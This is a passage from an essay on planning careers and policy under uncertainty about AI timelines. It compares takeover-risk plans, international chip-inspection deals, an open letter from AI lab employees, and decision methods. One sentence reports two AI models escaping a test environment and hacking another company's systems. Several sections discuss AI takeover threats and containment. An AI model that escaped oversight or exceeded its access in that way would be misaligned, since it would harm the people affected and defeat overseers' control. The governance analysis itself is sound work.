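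Kokotajlo, whose distribution Ord used as an example, has also moved his forecast earlier. His median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In its next update, the project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reported that he had shortened his AGI timeline by about a year over the first half of 2026, and he thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He still considered the mid-2030s quite possible, partly because nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can do research without people, or how much a shortage of computing power would slow it down.

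Earlier arrival dates make the master's degree look worse. If the years before 2029 account for more than 18% of the decision importance, and the next two periods keep their 45%, the degree is the worse choice even when early work gets no extra weight. The break-even of 1 point against 1.5 doesn't change, because Forethought's note lets readers choose the probabilities of its three dates. But when the note appeared in January 2026, its earliest scenario left people almost two years to act. By the autumn little more than one year remained, and a newcomer like the biologist could spend half of it learning the job.

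## Political conditions and who can act

How much time the biologist has also depends on other people's decisions. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to slow AI development, advanced AI could arrive years later. She can't affect whether they agree, but a president can, so a person's influence depends on both the scenario and their position. If the managers of AI companies ignore safety research, a researcher who joins one will achieve little, but someone who gets a law passed could force the managers to consider that research.

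Several authors have therefore sorted futures by who is willing to act on the risk and how much delay they will accept.

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, A through E, each suited to a different amount of political will. Less political will means less lead time, which is the time developers can spend on safety before a rival overtakes them.

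| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and use it for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Use its lead for safety work, then hand over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily |
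| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Get what safety research it can out of AI systems, with little computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He put it at about 45% under Plan D, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank. Plan D is roughly today's situation, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted. If the biologist joined one of those teams, it would grow by about a tenth.

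Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. One reason is the slope of the logistic curve, *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.248 under Plan D, where the risk of takeover is 45%, and 0.065 under Plan A, where it is 7%. The same push therefore does almost four times as much good under Plan D. Plan A is also unlikely to happen. Under Plan E the slope is still 0.188, but this overstates what a safety researcher could do, because hardly anyone would use her results. Greenblatt would therefore have people work on political will instead.

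All this concerns work within a given plan. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, CeSIA's head objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, when people could try to raise it. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk under each plan allow a rough comparison. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.01 × (45 − 7) = 0.38 percentage points. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, which cuts the gain to 0.26 points. Moving one point from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 0.01 × (75 − 45) = 0.30 points, if his figure for Plan E still stands.

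On the newer figures, making a careless company more likely to take minimal precautions is slightly better than making a treaty more likely by the same amount. It is probably easier too, since a few managers could agree to the precautions without waiting for two governments.

To compare this with research, suppose Plan D has a 40% chance. A researcher would then have to cut the risk within Plan D by 0.65 points to match someone who moved one point of probability from D to A (0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26). Neither is realistic for one person, and nobody has measured which one people come closer to achieving. The answer probably differs from person to person, because a good engineer may be a poor lobbyist.

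### Four scenarios and an off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sorted futures by how countries respond to AI and reached a different conclusion. They work at MIRI and wrote for the US national security community and researchers in AI governance. They describe four scenarios:

- *Off Switch and Halt*: countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
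- *US National Project*: the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere.
- *Light-Touch*: private companies carry on with little interference, much as they do now.
- *Threat of Sabotage*: countries keep progress slow by threatening to wreck one another's projects.

They rate each scenario on four kinds of catastrophe:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
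|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

*Light-Touch* covers most of what Greenblatt calls Plans C and D, since companies make the decisions in all of them. Greenblatt wants people to improve those futures from the inside. Barnett and Scher call the scenario extremely unsafe and doubt that it can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. They would rather use the time it does last to get out of it.

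Barnett and Scher rate how dangerous each future would be if it happened, not how likely it is, though they list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt. They address part of that difficulty by distinguishing an off switch from a halt. The off switch is the set of laws, institutions and equipment that would let countries stop when they decide to. People who disagree about whether to stop could still agree to build it, and Barnett and Scher think this should be uncontroversial. A halt might have to last for decades, until researchers can show that it is safe to continue.

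An engineer or lawyer can work on an off switch now, when there is little will to use one. But the work pays off only if somebody later has both the will and the authority to do so. (It could also pay off in a smaller way, for instance by helping governments find terrorists who misuse AI.)

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, with Greenblatt among its authors. Like *AI 2027*, it tells a detailed year-by-year story, but the project offers this one as a recommendation. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

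The story also revises the other plans. As Mowshowitz summarizes them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Plan B is to sabotage China's projects to gain time, Plan C is for the leader to use up its advantage working on safety, Plan D is to race, and a new Plan S is to shut development down.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that the deal depends on controlling chips, because only a few companies can design or make the kind that advanced AI needs. The two governments take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the huge data centers that hold most of them. They then move the chips into licensed sites where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

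Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the best human experts. For several years they use AI systems at that level to study alignment, inside data centers built to keep the systems from escaping.

Alexander gives three main reasons not to wait much longer than that. Agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did within about two years. Whoever hid the missing 1.5% of chips could eventually build something dangerous with them, though the project thinks this would take more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university laboratory might one day be able to train an AI that now needs a city-sized data center, and inspection would then no longer work.

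### Who would sponsor the deal?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview for 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

Most of the doubt is about politics. Alexander acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* that the story stipulates a wise America, while other countries act as they really would. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this assumed too much, because a president would want such a deal only if they believed that superintelligence is coming, that it is dangerous, and that any response must involve China. The reader added that a president this worried about AI companies would find it simpler to take them over, but the story has no branch in which that happens.

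Alexander expects Chinese leaders to share the American worries and to have an extra reason to sign a deal, because an enforced tie would be an improvement if China is losing the race. But Mowshowitz relays an objection that China might accept equality with America but never a deal that keeps it in second place, while America would insist on staying ahead. If that is right, the two countries could not agree on terms.

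Inspection assures each side that the other is keeping its promises, but it has no effect on whether either side wants to make them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman uses this point to dispute AI 2040's suggestion that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand the stakes. They might understand the stakes perfectly and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control to stronger AI that foreigners may inspect.

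Supporters answer that Plan A was never a prediction, which is fair, but the plan still needs a president willing to carry it out. They also argue that crises make impossible policies possible, and that whoever has a plan ready will then be heard. Mowshowitz draws a comparison with early 2020, when few people could imagine that governments would soon close most businesses and pay people to stay at home. That example shows that politics can change fast, but not that it will change in the direction Plan A needs, since a frightened government might just as easily race harder to develop AI.

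The most useful answer is Kokotajlo's revised plan, reported by Rodriguez and Cox, in which the US regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing America slows China too. Only one government, rather than two, would have to act at the start, and it has legal power over the leading companies. But the plan works only while Chinese developers keep building on American progress, and they would have a strong reason to stop once America slowed down.

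A sponsor would also have to spell out how the two countries would decide what to permit, and diplomats would probably spend most of their time on those decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, points out that Plan A hardly explains this process, though it explains at length how each country could watch the other's computers and even destroy them.

### What the authors disagree about

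Greenblatt, Barnett, Scher and Kokotajlo all think superintelligence could come soon and could be catastrophic. They disagree about how long an agreement would last and what researchers could achieve in the extra time.

A small model shows how these premises interact. Suppose an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. A ten-year deal then survives with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and a thirty-year halt with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Assume that thirty years of research always makes superintelligence safe, that ten years does so with probability *q*, and that if the agreement collapses, the race resumes and goes well with probability *r*. The chances of success are:

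- ten-year deal: 0.60*q* + 0.40*r*
- thirty-year halt: 0.21 + 0.79*r*

Someone who thinks a race almost always ends badly sets *r* near zero and should prefer the ten-year deal if *q* is more than about a third. Greenblatt's 45% risk for Plan D implies an *r* of about 55%, which raises the threshold for *q* to 71%, because a collapsed halt is less of a disaster if the race might go well. His 19% risk for Plan A suggests a *q* of about 81%, so he should favor the ten-year deal, as he does. If that 19% already includes the chance of collapse, *q* would be even higher.

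According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI told the project that its story was the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written. Soares expects that people studying alignment with the help of AI systems would probably settle on wrong answers. If that puts his *q* below a third, he should prefer the halt, and he says Plan S has a chance. He would welcome an attempt at Plan A mainly because it might turn up evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

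So each side's advice follows from its own premises, and more argument about chips won't settle their disagreement. A more durable treaty would strengthen the case for the halt. If its yearly chance of collapse were 2%, the threshold for someone with *r* near zero would rise from about a third to two thirds. Historians of arms control could help estimate that chance.

Many critics reject the premise that all these authors share. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the dispute over Plan A is really about how fast AI will progress, and he doesn't know the answer himself. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he suggests that both sides agree in advance on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear within a set period. Each side could accept this because it expects events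 to prove it right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would sign such an agreement and who would keep to it, since people have ignored many supposed warning signs before.

### Working backward from success

*AI 2040* is also a theory of victory. Starting from success and asking what each step toward it requires can reveal actors whom a planner would miss by starting from today's job advertisements. For Plan A, the steps run roughly like this:

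1. In 2040, developers build a superintelligence that they have good reason to trust. This takes researchers who understand alignment, and officials who refuse permission until they do.
2. The researchers need about ten years in which nobody races ahead. This takes inspectors at every large data center.
3. The inspectors need devices that show what chips are doing without exposing customers' private data. This takes hardware engineers.
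4. Two governments have to want the deal. In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new president acts in 2029.
5. Candidates and their advisers have to know about the danger before the crisis comes. This takes people who will explain it to them.

Only some of these people can usefully start now. Engineers can build the devices before there is a treaty, but data center inspections under a treaty have to wait for one. *Introducing Plan A* gives one to two years for building the devices, and Rodriguez and Cox report a starting cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% on the price of each new data center. An engineer with no background in AI risk could therefore matter more to this plan than many people who focus on it.

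Each added step makes a path more likely to fail, however. If each of the five steps had a 60% chance of succeeding given the ones before it, the whole path would have about an 8% chance. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore recommends keeping several independent paths open. A second path with the same 8% chance would raise the total to about 15%, provided it didn't fail for the same reasons. Plan A and a halt wouldn't qualify, because both need an American president who wants to slow down. Plan C might, since a single company could carry it out.

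### Who can do what

The table below groups the futures by how much political will there is. It combines suggestions by Kokotajlo and the head of CeSIA with a fair amount of inference.

| Actor | Little will (Plans D and E) | One company or government uses its lead (B and C) | International agreement (Plan A or a halt) | What would make the effort useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher | Get known safety measures into use | Direct AI systems' safety research during the lead | Study alignment in the open | Managers ignore her, or a careless rival gets there first |
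| Staff group | Dissent publicly when managers weaken a safety promise | Press leaders to spend the lead on safety | Tell governments which limits would work | Leaders expect rivals to race whatever they do |
| Funder | Pay for campaigners and outside researchers | Pay for independent checks on the leader | Pay for inspection devices before governments do | The money comes too late to hire anyone |
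| Campaigner | Get officials to consider loss of control at all | Demand rules for how the leader uses its lead | Build support for a deal, then defend it | Officials become alarmed but have no proposal to act on |
| Official | Require transparency and protect whistleblowers | Track chips and prevent theft of models | Negotiate, inspect and enforce | Superiors overrule her, or her staff don't understand AI |
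| Person outside the field | Answer a public consultation | Bring in a scarce skill, such as computer security | Build inspection devices, or vote for a candidate who backs a deal | She learns the skill too late, or nobody reads what she sends |

The same person's influence can vary greatly across a row. An official who drafts inspection rules has little to do under Plan E but may be indispensable under Plan A. The company researcher has something to do under every plan, which may partly explain why so many people who worry about AI become researchers.

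Some very small actions may matter more than they seem to. A UN consultation on AI drew 1,534 submissions, and the head of CeSIA counts fewer than 1% that raise risks to humanity's survival. If the submissions are being read, one more that raises those risks would be easy to notice.

The biologist is outside the field now, but either job offer would move her into another row. She would be a researcher at the AI company, probably under Plan D, or an official at the public institution. Kokotajlo's change of mind makes the institution's offer more attractive. Under a joint deal, the institution might have nothing to inspect until China signed. If America regulates its own companies first, an American institution of this kind would have work as soon as Congress gave it a mandate.

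### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a large test of the staff-group row. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace. The published list had 1,171 names at one point, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, soon counted 1,224.

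The letter calls for something close to Barnett and Scher's off switch, but not for their halt or for a slowdown now. This helps explain why so many people could sign it. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take.

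John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A simple game shows how this could change what companies do. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and a company's payoffs are:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
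| Company races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Two companies that would both prefer to slow down together might still race, because each doubts that the other will slow. A list of names from the rival's senior staff could raise *p* enough to change the choice.

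But if racing against a rival who slows down is worth 4, racing is better whatever *p* is. Only enforcement would help then, not a letter, which is presumably why the signatories want tools as well as declarations. Schulman would like the companies to start designing such tools voluntarily. That could work in the first version of the game but not in the second.

It's difficult to say what the letter caused, but two companies responded publicly to questions about it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, including on the ability to slow down. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

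The letter may not have changed either company's view, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, according to The Decoder, so it isn't a clear case of staff persuading leaders. The two nonprofits that helped organize it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, may have had more influence than most signatories, but nobody can tell that from the list of names.

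Another cause was OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's systems. In a podcast interview that week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Gold connects that remark to the escape, and Altman might have said the same without the letter.

Mowshowitz writes that the letter raised his hopes for humanity's survival, both through its impact and because it showed how much support there was. If a thousand employees already held this view in June, the letter revealed their support but did not create it. Revealing it could still matter a great deal in the first version of the game, where companies act on what they believe about one another. Showing that it did would require evidence that a company made a decision differently afterward, and some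 evidence that it did so because of what it had learned about its rivals.

### What campaigners can show

Campaigners have a similar problem. In Canada, an employee of the campaign group ControlAI, working alone, brought together a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed a public statement on superintelligence, and hearings on the subject followed. *The current bottleneck is political will*, written by the head of CeSIA, credits the campaigner with triggering the hearings. This is the piece's best example of a very small group getting a visible result, because few other people were involved. However, the evidence comes from an ally who runs a similar organization and admits to having a stake in the question.

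The United States is harder to judge. By the middle of 2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. If the trend continued, another 40 would join them in the next five and a half months. A campaigner who met all of these members could sincerely claim to have persuaded each one, even if most would have spoken up anyway. (The trend itself probably includes the effect of earlier campaigns, so she can't simply subtract it either.)

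Events can also raise political awareness. CeSIA's head suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's meeting with the White House may have done more to raise political awareness of cyberattacks than all civil society groups combined. But in meetings, ministers' staff were usually interested only in cyberattacks, not in loss of control. A campaigner might have the most influence by explaining the implications of such an event just after it happens, while people are briefly paying attention.

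A single conversation does little to change attitudes. In one study of doorstep canvassing, talks of about ten minutes shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, even though this was one of the most effective methods known. CeSIA's head infers that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, and that the field has too few people to deliver it. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the post proposes one to three advocates for every researcher.

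That proposal depends on how much advocates achieve, which these examples don't show. Campaigners could learn more by randomly choosing which of two similar groups of legislators to approach first, and recording what members of both groups say in public before approaching the second group.

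## Testing actions across scenarios, and scenarios against events

Few people have such evidence, so anyone who weights scenarios by influence is largely guessing. A planner who distrusts her guesses can instead look for a robust action, which does acceptably well in many scenarios. She still has to judge how useful each action would be in each scenario, but she needs only rough probabilities, and some methods require none.

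### Stress tests

In a stress test, a planner checks one plan against each scenario to find where it would fail. The Government Office for Science designed its scenarios partly for this. It left out any UK government action so that officials could add a proposed policy to each scenario and see what difference it would make.

*Assumption-based planning* is a stricter version. The RAND Corporation, where Kahn had written his scenarios, developed it to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners start from a written plan, list the assumptions whose failure would ruin it, and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each, they look for a *shaping action*, which makes failure less likely; a *hedging action*, to take if the assumption starts to fail; and a *signpost*, an event that would show it failing.

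The plan for the biologist's public institution assumes that the important decisions about AI are at least three years away. That assumption fails if advanced AI arrives fast. The founders could ask for temporary powers while the full law goes through, as a shaping action, and arrange to lend their first inspectors to an existing agency, as a hedge. A good signpost would be whether the institution has a budget by a stated date.

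### Choosing without probabilities

A stress test can expose weaknesses in every plan, and the biologist still has to pick one. Suppose she is comparing work aimed at early arrival (such as the company job), institution building, and general skills like statistics and management, which she could use almost anywhere. The scores below are invented. The number in parentheses is her *regret*, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best choice for that future:

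| | Fast advanced AI | Slow advanced AI | No advanced AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-arrival work | 10 (0) | 3 (5) | 0 (5) | 5 |
| Institution building | 1 (9) | 8 (0) | 5 (0) | 9 |
| General skills | 6 (4) | 6 (2) | 3 (2) | 4 |

Under the *minimax regret* rule, she chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. That action is general skills, which leaves her at most 4 points below what she could have had.

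With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for the three futures, early-arrival work is best, with an expected value of 5.9, against 3.9 for institution building and 5.4 for general skills. With 40%, 35% and 25%, the values are 5.05, 4.45 and 5.25, so general skills are best. The best choice in this example depends only on the chance of fast arrival. Early-arrival work is best if that chance is above 3/7 (about 43%), institution building is best if it is below 2/7 (about 29%), and general skills are best in between. Someone who puts the chance at around a third can therefore choose general skills on expected value alone, without a special rule for robustness.

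Minimax regret is less attractive when she knows something about the probabilities. Even if fast arrival had only a 2% chance, she would have to reject institution building because of what happens in that future.

Under this rule, adding an option that the biologist rejects can also change her choice among the others. Suppose a friend invites her to join a risky start-up that would be worth 12 if AI arrives fast and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 8, so she turns it down. But the best score for fast arrival is now 12, which raises the largest regret for general skills to 6 and leaves early-arrival work at 5, so she should switch to early-arrival work. This is a fairly serious objection, since anyone can change the recommendation by adding a far-fetched option to the list.

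A very cautious person could choose the action with the best worst case, which is again general skills, with a minimum of 3. Another rule is to choose the action that is best in the most futures. That is institution building, which is best in two of the three, but it also has the largest regret and, with the first set of probabilities, the lowest expected value. If she split fast arrival into easy and hard alignment, and early-arrival work were best in both, the two actions would tie at two futures each. So the result of a rule that ignores probabilities can depend heavily on how she divides the futures into classes.

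### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for problems with far more than three possible futures. It grew out of a dispute at RAND over computer simulations of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there, and both sides' forces were already known. Skeptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict the war. The modelers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The skeptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody would trust the models' predictions.

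Lempert's group thinks the skeptics should have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to send. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that *robust decision making* is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts and decision makers first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The analysts then simulate each option in hundreds or thousands of futures and record where it misses the goals. An algorithm searches those failures for a short description of what they have in common, such as "high demand and low rainfall" for a water plan. The decision makers use these descriptions as their scenarios, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

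Here the analysts learn which uncertainties matter by seeing when a particular plan fails. Most people build scenarios in the opposite order. The UK office, for example, chose its uncertainties first and left departments to find out which of their policies failed.

In an early application, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidize low-emission technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and from these they selected 1,611 futures that were as different from one another as possible. Although every one of them fitted the same 50 years of history, projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining taxes and subsidies turned out to be robust, both by minimax regret and by the number of futures in which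 it did well. (People who extend AI trends from a few years of data might take note of that factor of ten.)

No simulation of the arrival of advanced AI is as trustworthy as an economic model, and even economic models are poor. But the biologist can do a small version on paper. She might suspect that her score of 10 for early-arrival work is the least certain number in the table. If the true score is 8, that work beats general skills only if the chance of fast arrival is above 60%. If the true score is 14, the chance only has to be above 27%. So the plan "join the company" fails if fast arrival is unlikely or if one more employee achieves little. She could learn about the second condition by talking to people who work there. The method can't help with futures that she and everyone she consults have left out.

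### Hedging

A hedge is a bet that pays off when things go badly. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, explains the idea with a farmer who expects to harvest 100 bushels of wheat, has costs of $550, and will get between $4 and $8 a bushel. At the expected price of $6, he makes $50. At $4, he loses $150. If a trader agrees now to buy the whole crop at $5.90 a bushel, the farmer makes $40 whatever the market price, giving up $10 of expected profit to remove the risk of a loss.

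Carrying an umbrella when there is a 10% chance of rain is also a hedge. In such cases nobody is on the other side trying to make a profit, so a hedge can be well worth it. The post distinguishes hedging from changing the odds, which is what a hiker does by moving the hike to another day. The biologist could hedge against a pandemic by stockpiling protective equipment, or change the odds of one by persuading laboratories to handle viruses more safely.

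Some risks can't be hedged. A bet that the US government will default on its debt is hard to collect, because the default would probably also ruin whoever owes the money. If someone bets on human extinction and wins, they can't be paid at all. A person who expects extinction could instead borrow now and promise to repay if the world survives, but the lender has to trust that someone who expects no future will still have the money. Yudkowsky has such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. According to the post, Yudkowsky has to keep money set aside to repay Caplan, so he gains nothing from the bet even if he is right.

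The author's answer is *survival-weighting*, planning private life around the futures in which one is still alive to benefit. The author and their spouse sold their OpenAI equity partly because they think that if they are around to enjoy the money in 2040, the company's shares have probably become worthless. In an invented example, a share sells for $100 today. There is a 60% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, in which case the share first rises to $500, and a 40% chance that it doesn't, in which case the share is worth $60 on average. The expected price is $324, which favors holding the share. But someone who wants the money for old age will be alive to use it only if there is no catastrophe, when the share is worth $60 on average, so she should sell now.

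The reasoning is sound for a pension because the money is worth nothing to her in the other futures, but it doesn't apply to all spending. A donor who wants to fund safety research just before a dangerous transition would want to be rich in the future where AI shares soar. That donor might sensibly keep the shares, unless so many other donors hold AI shares that money is plentiful by then.

The author applies the same thinking to work, with mixed results. They looked into protection against biological risks because, although these made up only a few percentage points of the expected future, one person might plausibly affect them. That turned out to be less plausible than they had hoped.

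### Spreading a community's bets

The farmer can hedge by selling half his crop in advance, but the biologist can't hedge the same way because half an institution is of little use. If she spent two and a half years at the company and then two and a half in government, she might still be a beginner at both. A group can spread its effort without any of its members having to split their time.

Suppose seven people have the scores in the table, and two of them do early-arrival work while five work on general skills. Their average score is 7.1 if AI arrives fast, 5.1 if it arrives slowly and 2.1 if it never comes, which is about 2.9 below the best possible score in each future. No single choice in the table has a largest regret that low.

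People who care only about expected value also have a reason to spread out, because the first person to take up a kind of work usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose each additional person adds 10% less than the one before. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first recruit should do early-arrival work (5.9), the second should learn general skills (5.4), and the third should do early-arrival work (5.9 × 0.9 = 5.3). After eight people, four are doing each, and the ninth should build the institution, because its 3.9 is now slightly more than a fifth person would add to early-arrival work (3.87) and more than a fifth would add by learning general skills (3.5). So the biologist's best choice depends on what everyone else has already chosen, and it can be institution building even if she thinks fast arrival is the most likely future.

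She therefore has less reason to hedge within her own career than she might think. If she cares about the total result, it doesn't matter whether she was the one who turned out to be useful. This fits Ord's advice that different people should specialize in different arrival dates. But people who read the same forecasts and talk to the same friends tend to make the same choice, which leaves nobody preparing for the futures they all think unlikely. A funder who can see who is working on what can correct this better than any one of them.

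### Do scenario exercises improve judgment?

All this assumes that people decide better after working through scenarios. There have been surprisingly few tests. When Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched the literature, they found only three experiments, all on students. (One field study had found that companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more money, but it couldn't rule out that successful companies are simply more likely to hold scenario workshops.)

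Two of the experiments measured confidence and got opposite results. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students estimate quantities such as a company's market share and give a range around each estimate. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, so they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek reported in 1996 that psychology undergraduates who saw scenarios became more confident in 50-year forecasts, such as the murder rate in Chicago, than a control group that saw none. Schoemaker's students knew more about their topics, but his experiment had no control group, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

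The third experiment concerned the framing effect, people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the effect. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just put effort into a careful method may be inclined to think it helped.

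Phadnis and colleagues tested experts on real decisions in three day-long workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments for the next 30 years. The participants included chief executives of freight companies, government planners and academics. In the morning, each participant discussed one scenario, assigned at random within each professional group, and used poker chips to vote on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, they heard the results for all the scenarios. They answered the same questionnaire about the investments a few days before the workshop, after the morning session and after the afternoon session.

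| Workshop | What the researchers compared | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department, 16 investments | Share of judgments held with the highest certainty | 46% | 46% |
| Ocean port, 15 investments | Average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal agency, 13 types of infrastructure | Share of choices for the least flexible strategy | 65% | 50% |
| Federal agency | Share for a fairly flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |

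Average confidence barely changed, although more than half of the individual judgments did. The clearest effect was a shift toward flexible strategies, such as setting aside money for a type of project without committing to particular projects. Half of the final choices were still for the least flexible strategy.

There was no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. The 351 pairs of choices at the federal agency came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent pairs would be. The organizers also led a discussion about which investments were useful across many scenarios, and participants may have inferred from it that flexibility was the right answer. Nobody knows yet whether the flexible choices were better.

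The morning results are more worrying for readers of AI scenarios. At the port, participants changed 71% of their judgments after working through a single scenario. Among the changed judgments about investments that looked useful in that scenario, 63% became more favorable, compared with 47% of changed judgments overall. Scenarios were assigned at random, so these shifts in opinion about real investments had nothing to do with how likely each future was. Only participants who had been completely certain beforehand mostly kept their judgments, changing 37% of them. Someone who reads only one AI scenario is in the same position as these experts were after the morning session.

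Later work is somewhat encouraging. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Multiple scenarios helped players switch by making them believe in a new strategy, though how much this helped depended on how well they had been doing. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016), a study of four companies, found that participants began to decide more intuitively. That could be good for managers with 20 years in an industry, but it is less welcome in decisions about AI, where nobody has much experience to draw on.

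These studies mostly compare using scenarios with using none, or with using older planning tools. For AI strategy, a comparison with forecasts would be more useful, because the real choice is between scenarios and forecasts. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) set up an experiment making that comparison for a fisheries problem in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, and they also noted how little research there was.

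### Why detailed stories seem likely

Schoemaker thought scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. People are usually too sure of their own expectations, and a vivid story about a different future makes them less sure because they find detailed stories more believable than they should.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this *conjunction effect* in 1983. They had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. But the longer story can't be more likely, because every future that fits it also fits the shorter one. The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes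 the longer story easier to imagine.

A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of being entirely right. That is not a flaw in a story written to test plans, but readers make a mistake when they treat its vividness as evidence for the class of scenarios it belongs to. The biologist can guard against this by writing down her estimate of the probability of fast arrival before she reads the story. If her estimate is higher afterward, she should be able to name the argument that raised it.

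### How AI scenarios have fared

One advantage of a detailed scenario is that events can contradict it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the group's scenario with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, it estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65%, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

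| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of the year (up from 72%) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI is worth $500 billion in June | It reached that value by October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |

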